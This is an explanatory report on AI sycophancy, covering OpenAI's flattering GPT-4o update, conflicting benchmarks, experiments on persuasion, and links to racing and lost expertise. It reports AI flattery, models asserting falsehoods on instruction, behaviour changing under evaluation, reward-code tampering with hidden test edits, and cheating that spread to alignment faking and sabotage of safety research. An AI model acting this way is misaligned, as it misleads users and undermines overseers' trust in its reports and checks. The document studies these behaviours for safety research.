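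A developer can also make a model more sycophantic by accident. OpenAI did this with an update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

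In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

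This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. But the explanation fits the theory well, because the person who presses the button also asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these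 impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then took their approval as evidence that the training had worked. People's liking for agreement could distort both the training and the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles and their own experience, not by whether it had pleased them.

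By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and in October 2025 it published results from new tests of emotional reliance and mental health in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

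### Why the tests disagree

A model can look much better on one test of sycophancy than on another. Yang and colleagues used three published tests:

- *SycEval* asks questions with known answers, then objects to the model's reply with increasing force, ending with a citation. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The test by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is how often the model takes the user's side.
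- *ELEPHANT*, the test by Cheng and colleagues, asks for personal advice. The score Yang and colleagues report combines how often the model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

The table compares each model straight after pre-training with the finished version.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
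| Perez and colleagues | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Over all of their later training, the three models got better at sticking to a correct answer and worse at resisting the user's opinions. A developer could truthfully report that sycophancy fell by choosing *SycEval*, or that it rose by choosing either of the other two tests.

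The percentages also mean different things. On *SycEval* the ideal score is zero. On the test by Perez and colleagues, a model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50 per cent, because each question has only two options. On *ELEPHANT* it is natural to compare a model's score with people's, since people also comfort each other. In all three tests another AI model grades the answers, which adds errors.

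### Does a kind answer count as sycophancy?

Some of these tests can penalize appropriate warmth. If a grieving person says they feel guilty for not visiting their father more often, a comforting reply is usually good, but *ELEPHANT* may count it as sycophantic. Comparing models with people shows whether models comfort users more often than people would, but not whether a particular reply was inappropriate.

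Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to solve this by judging the user's claim before judging the answer. Their grader labels each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and flags an answer only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. It agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples, though the labellers were three of the researchers. Even with this stricter definition, the researchers found inappropriate agreement in current models.

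The objection is weak when a question has a right answer. An assistant that abandons a correct medical fact because the user disliked it is not being kind to that user. But warmth and error, though distinct, may be linked in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors, who found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly, a change that a test counting only agreement would have missed.

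### Is sycophancy becoming less common?

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are less sycophantic. On a test that OpenAI runs before release, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and its reasoning version scored 4, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results.

A different benchmark gives the opposite impression. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists these rates from April 2026:

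| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 |

GPT-5.2 did 19 points worse here than GPT-4o, a much older model. If each rate comes from 100 cases, as the title suggests, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two listings cover different versions of GPT-5 and different tests, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks after the GPT-4o episode, and a company is likely to improve most on the test it uses.

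For newer models, much of the evidence comes from automated audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model tests the new model in invented situations and another grades its behaviour. The grader scores every session for every kind of fault, including faults that were unlikely to arise in that session. Anthropic therefore treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models, and they don't show how often an ordinary user will get a sycophantic answer.

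The same audit found that a model can improve in some kinds of honesty and get worse in others. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. But it was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, and when it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something false. This resembles sycophancy because the model puts someone's wishes ahead of the truth, though those instructions normally come from the business that deploys the model rather than from the user.

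Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about Mythos 5.2, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43 per cent of audit sessions, up from 35 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If a model resists flattery mainly when it thinks someone is grading it, its audit score will overstate how well it resists flattery in ordinary use.

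Most tests also begin with an empty conversation, while many assistants now remember information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. It also rose when the models were first shown a personal conversation with somebody else, but fell slightly after a long stretch of impersonal analysis. The crude flattery of April 2025 has probably become rarer in models whose developers test for it, but tests that begin with an empty conversation may underestimate how readily an assistant agrees with a user it has months of information about.

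## Can sycophancy lead to large-scale harm?

Sycophancy can badly harm individuals. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people certain of outlandish beliefs, and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These harms fall on one person at a time. To contribute to a catastrophe, sycophancy would have to mislead people whose decisions affect many others, or develop into more dangerous behaviour by the AI itself.

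### What a flattering answer changes

The clearest evidence that agreement alters people's judgement comes from experiments on personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third. In two of the three, people imagined being in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

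The table shows how far people who received the agreeing reply differed from the rest, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

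In the real disputes, this meant that participants believed 25 per cent more strongly that they were right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the live conversations, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from a critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants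 may have been right not to apologise. Because they measured everything straight after a single conversation, the study doesn't show how long the effects last.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, a second with one that questioned their views, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

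*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot told to agree with users hardened their opinions slightly, making their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raising their certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

A later experiment in the series tested the effects of praise and information separately. Chatbots that supplied one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but chatbots that affirmed people without giving facts did not. Praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped giving compliments could therefore still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.

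Two other studies found no hardening of people's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could raise it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave AI advice to 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, offering more reasons for whatever people already leaned towards, yet on average its advice moved them away from it. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite.

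A possible explanation is that people who lean towards an option have usually already thought of the reasons for it. Even a biased list may include a few reasons against it, and those are the ones they hadn't heard. If so, sycophancy is most harmful when it leaves out the reasons against completely.

### False certainty from true facts

Chandra and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how selective agreement can mislead even someone who reasons without error. A user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then finds two new facts and tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever fact better supports what she just said. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard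 formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose the claim is true, the user starts undecided, and 60 per cent of facts support the claim while 40 per cent count against it. If the claim were false, these proportions would be reversed. Each misleading fact multiplies her odds in favour of the false answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each helpful fact divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99 per cent certain of the false answer once she has heard twelve more misleading facts than helpful ones.

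Now suppose the chatbot always tries to agree but never lies. When she states the false opinion, it can support her unless both facts are helpful, so she hears a misleading fact 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true opinion, she hears one only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4²). If *p* is her belief in the false answer:

Pr(next fact is misleading) = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

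| Belief in the false answer | Misleading facts from a sycophantic chatbot | Misleading facts from an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 59% | 40% |
| 99% | 64% | 40% |

While she is undecided, the chatbot's bias cancels out, and she hears the same mix of helpful and misleading facts as she would from an impartial source. But three misleading facts in a row would raise her belief in the false answer to 77 per cent, past the tipping point of 71 per cent, beyond which she can expect to hear more misleading facts than helpful ones. If conversations can continue indefinitely, about 15 per cent of such users eventually become 99 per cent certain of the false answer, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who talk to an impartial chatbot.

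If the chatbot can also invent facts and always agrees, half of all users end up certain of the false answer. Which answer each user believes then depends only on the opinion they happened to state first.

The "ideal" user of the paper's title calculates perfectly but is wrong about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is as she goes, which makes her much safer, though not immune. Carefully selected true facts mislead her more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

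If this better-informed user starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent certain of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. People who think their adviser is impartial are in greater danger, and participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

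The user in the model also has nobody else to ask. A frank colleague or a practical test could break the cycle, so the model applies best to someone who relies on a single adviser about a question whose answer will not soon become clear.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines a chatbot that generates its examples from the user's own guess. Each user becomes more certain of their initial guess, but the average belief across a large group of users doesn't move towards the truth or away from it, so a survey of average opinion might miss the effect.

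### Why persuasion is a different test

Some of the best evidence about AI and opinion in everyday use seems reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began to argue quietly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and then a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view moved their support by 21 points.

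The covert arguments were rare and short. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to that chatbot never encountered the subject. When it came up, the relevant sentences typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest. In a side experiment on opinions about social media, about two fifths of the initial effect had disappeared three weeks later.

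Because this experiment tested persuading people out of their beliefs rather than agreeing with those beliefs, its result can't be applied directly to sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring up a subject, because the user raises it and states an opinion. It is also less likely to put people off. Users of the covertly arguing chatbot rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

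However, agreement can do less to change an opinion that the user already holds. It would probably strengthen the opinion or keep the user from finding out that it is wrong, and Velez and colleagues tested for neither effect. Their result does suggest caution about experiments that pay people to discuss a chosen topic, including most experiments on sycophancy, because such conversations may be uncommon in ordinary use.

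AI can also be very good at changing people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), chatbots lowered belief in conspiracy theories about events that were still unfolding. People who had discussed the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with a chatbot were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. A sycophantic adviser therefore does harm partly by withholding corrections that a franker one would give.

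But AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

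The available evidence probably explains why this differs from the model in which true facts alone create false certainty. Most conspiracy theories have few accurate arguments in their favour, so an AI that has to be accurate soon runs out of them. In the model, however, 40 per cent of the true facts point the wrong way. Questions such as whether an invasion would succeed or whether a new AI system is safe are usually closer to the model, with plenty of true facts on both sides.

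### Leaders who want to hear yes

A leader might describe a military plan to an AI system, be told that the plan is sound, and start a war that a franker adviser would have argued against. Military staff can already ask commercial chatbots such questions, because the American defence department has offered them to its personnel since December 2025. But there is no well-documented case of a sycophantic AI contributing to a decision to go to war. The experiments on sycophancy involved members of the public, with little at stake beyond a personal quarrel or a political opinion.

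In a 2024 study of simulated conflicts, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that five language models playing national leaders tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably. This is dangerous in itself, but the models were making the decisions, so the study doesn't show whether they would endorse a human leader's bad plan.

The argument therefore relies mainly on what happens when human advisers flatter. In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast explained why even well-run organisations produce "yes men". Subordinates who are judged partly by whether their findings match their manager's impression gain by reporting what they think the manager believes. In 2011 Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues rated their judgement more highly and were less likely to change a failing strategy. The study was observational,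 so the explanation may be that overconfident executives attract more flatterers.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American military researchers studied captured documents and interviewed former officials. The researchers described a government in which people hid bad news from Saddam Hussein because delivering it could get them killed.

An AI adviser could be better or worse than a frightened official. It has no career to protect, so a leader who asks it for the strongest case against a plan may well get one. But the leader has to want that case, and Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them. A leader who has surrounded himself with flatterers seems unlikely to choose an AI that argues with him.

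A single AI model can also advise a leader's whole staff, so several endorsements may come from the same source. Suppose half of the leader's plans are sound. An honest adviser endorses 90 per cent of the sound plans and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, so an endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50 to 82 per cent. Three independent endorsements would raise it to 99 per cent. A sycophantic adviser endorses 98 per cent of the sound plans and 80 per cent of the unsound ones, so its endorsement raises the chance to only 55 per cent. If three officers each consulted the same sycophantic model and repeated its answer, the leader might mistake their answers for independent, honest endorsements and feel 99 per cent sure of a plan when the chance that it was sound was closer to 55 per cent.

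In experiments on personal disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This hints at a further danger, because misjudging how an adversary will react can be disastrous in an international crisis. But such a crisis is very different from a quarrel between friends or relatives, and governments also have intelligence agencies, allies and generals who may object. AI flattery would do the most damage where a leader had already stopped listening to them.

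### Research that finds what it hoped for

Safety researchers increasingly rely on AI in their work, and developers have strong reasons to hope their models are safe. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that early advanced AI could produce plausible but wrong solutions to the problem of controlling even more capable systems. Developers might accept these solutions because they could not spot the errors.

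An AI assistant could encourage this mistake without stating anything false. Analysing an experiment involves many choices, such as which test runs to exclude and how to define success. Suppose a safety technique does nothing, and an assistant tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of making the technique look effective. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the assistant reports only that analysis, the researcher gets a true but badly misleading result, much like the user of the sycophantic chatbot that never lies.

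Andrew Hall and colleagues at Stanford tested something close to this in early 2026. They gave AI coding agents the data from published studies that had found little or no effect, and pressed the agents for a significant result. The agents generally refused to manipulate the analysis when asked outright. But when the researchers framed the request as a way to report uncertainty and asked for the largest plausible estimate, the agents tried many analyses and produced inflated results. This is direct evidence that AI can help researchers fool themselves, although the agents were following a loaded request rather than volunteering a flattering answer, and the studies came from social science, not AI safety.

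In a simpler analogy, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". An AI then supplied more examples over three rounds. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who worked with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot.

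Batista and Griffiths attribute the difference to the chatbot's tendency to offer examples that fit the user's guess, but other results from the same experiment complicate this explanation. When the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and agreeable, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule, twice as many as with the ordinary chatbot. Among people shown examples chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4 per cent among those shown examples chosen to confirm it. The variety of the random examples may have helped more than the absence of flattery. The participants were also members of the public doing a task that took about five minutes, whereas a professional researcher should know to look for evidence against a favoured idea.

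This route would end in catastrophe only if a flattering result concerned a system capable of enormous harm, the developer relied on that result when deciding to use the system, and rival teams and later tests missed the error. Nobody has documented such a sequence. But of the two ways in which agreement might mislead powerful people, this one has closer experimental support, because the agents in the Stanford study produced misleading research, not just agreeable conversation.

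### From flattery to tampering

Sycophancy might also lead to catastrophe without misleading anyone important, if a system trained to win approval learned more dangerous ways of winning it. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, described this risk in 2021. She used "sycophant" for any AI that aims to appear to do well by its developers' standards, whatever the long-term consequences. Such a system might flatter people while it was weak, but once it was strong, it might deceive them or take control of how they measured its performance.

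In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested a small version of this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of artificial tasks in which progressively worse behaviour earned a reward:

1. The model could win approval by matching a user's political views.
2. It could do so by overrating a user's work.
3. It could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete.

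The researchers then gave the model a task it had never been trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering people made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

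The experiment showed that a model that learns to game its training can go on to do so in a more serious way that nobody rewarded. It did not show that flattery alone leads to this, because by the last stage the researchers had already rewarded the model for falsifying a checklist, which is much closer to altering a reward than praising a poor poem is. They had also designed the tasks to make misconduct easy, and even then the worst behaviour was rare.

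Later work found a much stronger spread of misbehaviour, starting from cheating on programming tasks. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

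One of the remedies suggests why the behaviour spread. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Apparently, the model had been learning that it was the kind of system that breaks rules, and permission to cheat stopped it from learning this. Flattery may carry less of this risk than cheating, since a model that praises a user's poem is not obviously breaking a rule. It could carry more risk if the praise contradicts the model's own assessment of the poem and the model learns that its developers reward lying. Neither experiment can show which is true, because neither tested for sabotage in a model trained on flattery alone.

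Evidence from models in public use doesn't suggest that these faults always occur together. OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o update mention no sabotage, and in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, one kind of honesty improved while another got worse. The link to sabotage is better supported for cheating on tasks than for flattery, so a developer who finds that a model flatters users has reason to check whether it also cheats, but not to assume that it does.

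## Do racing, lost expertise and sycophancy make one another worse?

An enabler can do damage by weakening a safeguard or by strengthening another enabler. Each of the three enablers could strengthen either of the other two, so there are six possible links. In the table, "measured" means researchers have estimated an effect, "documented" means there is evidence of the link from at least one real company, and "conjecture" means the link rests on argument.

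| Link | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to sycophancy | Companies competing for users reward answers that people like | Documented at one company |
| Racing to lost expertise | Companies hand work to AI to keep up, and staff lose practice | Documented for the handover, conjecture for the lost skill |
| Sycophancy to lost expertise | People return to an agreeable assistant and practise less | Conjecture, with some steps measured separately |
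| Lost expertise to racing | A developer that works badly without AI finds it costlier to slow down | Measured for the help AI gives, conjecture for the rest |
| Lost expertise to sycophancy | Raters who can't judge an answer reward the one that pleases them | Conjecture |
| Sycophancy to racing | Agreeable AI advisers assure developers that hurried systems are safe | Conjecture |

### Competing for users who like flattery

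Before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the trial, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

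After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company chose that version because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

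Turley's message is the best evidence for this link, because it connects rivals, a less flattering model and a growth target. It doesn't show that OpenAI then made its models more flattering to meet the target. A company with no rivals would also want people to come back, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users are a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A better test would be whether a company's models become more sycophantic after a competitor takes some of its users.

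Competitors in the same race have also behaved differently. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before the GPT-4o episode showed that OpenAI needed one. Some customers also have little use for flattery. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, then fell short of several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. A business can check its coding assistant's answers by running the code. Competition probably encourages flattery most where customers can't check answers so easily.

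### Handing over work to keep up

AI companies are quickly delegating their own research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems do a growing share of the company's AI development, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Competition is part of the reason. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus has to warn investors about almost anything that could hurt the business, so this is weaker evidence than an internal decision would be, though the company had no obvious reason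 to invent the claim.

Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company adds that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a further warning that Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, to the point where people find them hard to understand and control.

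Engineers can lose the ability to oversee a process without becoming less skilled. An engineer who could find the flaw in any single piece of code still can't read 30,000 changes a day. Anthropic's statements are good evidence that delegation can weaken oversight, but they don't show that its engineers are losing skill. Researchers could check for a loss of skill by repeatedly testing engineers without AI at companies that delegate quickly and companies that delegate slowly, while accounting for the training each company provides.

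### Does flattery keep people from practising?

Sycophancy could lead to lost expertise if people use an agreeable assistant more because they like it, and so practise less and lose skill. Separate experiments support the first and last steps of this argument. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13 per cent more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side, and other researchers found that learners who let AI supply the answers often did worse without it.

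Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) combine such steps in *AI Epistemic Risks*. They discuss persuasion and manipulation (including sycophancy), the habit of letting AI do one's thinking, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people encounter. They conclude that these "likely amplify one another".

Even if every step is real, the combined effect could be small. Suppose people do half their practice with AI, and doing all of it with AI would lower their test scores by 6 points, the gap that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. If flattery increased AI use by 13 per cent, the share of practice done with AI would rise from 50 to 56.5 per cent, and the loss would grow from 3 points to 3.4. The calculation is crude, because being inclined to return to an AI is not the same as using it more, and years of reliance may do far more harm than one short session.

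Sycophancy could also erode expertise without making people use AI more. A trainee whose assistant calls a clumsy report excellent has less reason to write a better one. An assistant trained to please may also give a finished answer when a hint would have taught more, since many learners prefer the answer.

Researchers could measure the whole chain by randomly giving people a frank or an agreeable assistant, recording how much they use it over several months, and then testing them without it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a study with part of this design, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But these outcomes don't measure skill, and people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

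Lost expertise might in turn make AI more sycophantic, because raters who can't recognise a false belief may reward an answer that repeats it. The reward model for Claude 2 had most trouble with misconceptions that were hard to recognise, and less skilled raters would presumably miss more of them. But extending this result from one reward model to a general decline in raters' skill is a guess.

The link from sycophancy to racing is equally speculative. If AI assistants praise a developer's safety tests, the developer may come to think the danger is low, and in most models of racing, developers who believe this go faster.

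### When slowing down means working without AI

The best measurements are of how much AI now helps its own developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

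Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change.

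The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or its models less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

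Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about itself. Its safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated, which Zinner describes as two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July, but agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe.

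To double overall progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the work must now speed up perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

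Slowing down therefore puts a developer further behind its rivals than it used to. If developers now move twice as fast, one that stops for six months while a rival carries on falls behind by what used to be a full year's progress instead of half a year's.

But the developer would fall behind mainly because AI is useful, not because its staff had lost skill. Suppose its staff were as capable as ever and worked without AI for those six months. They would make half a year's progress at the old rate while the rival made a year's worth, leaving a gap of 0.5 years. If lost skill had made them a fifth less productive than before, the gap would be 0.6 years. METR's figures concern the first 0.5 years, and only the extra 0.1 comes from lost expertise.

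When one company's AI fails, switching to another's may not always be possible. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) describes user reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all failing on 3 September 2026. The reports don't show how much work stopped or how well people managed without AI.

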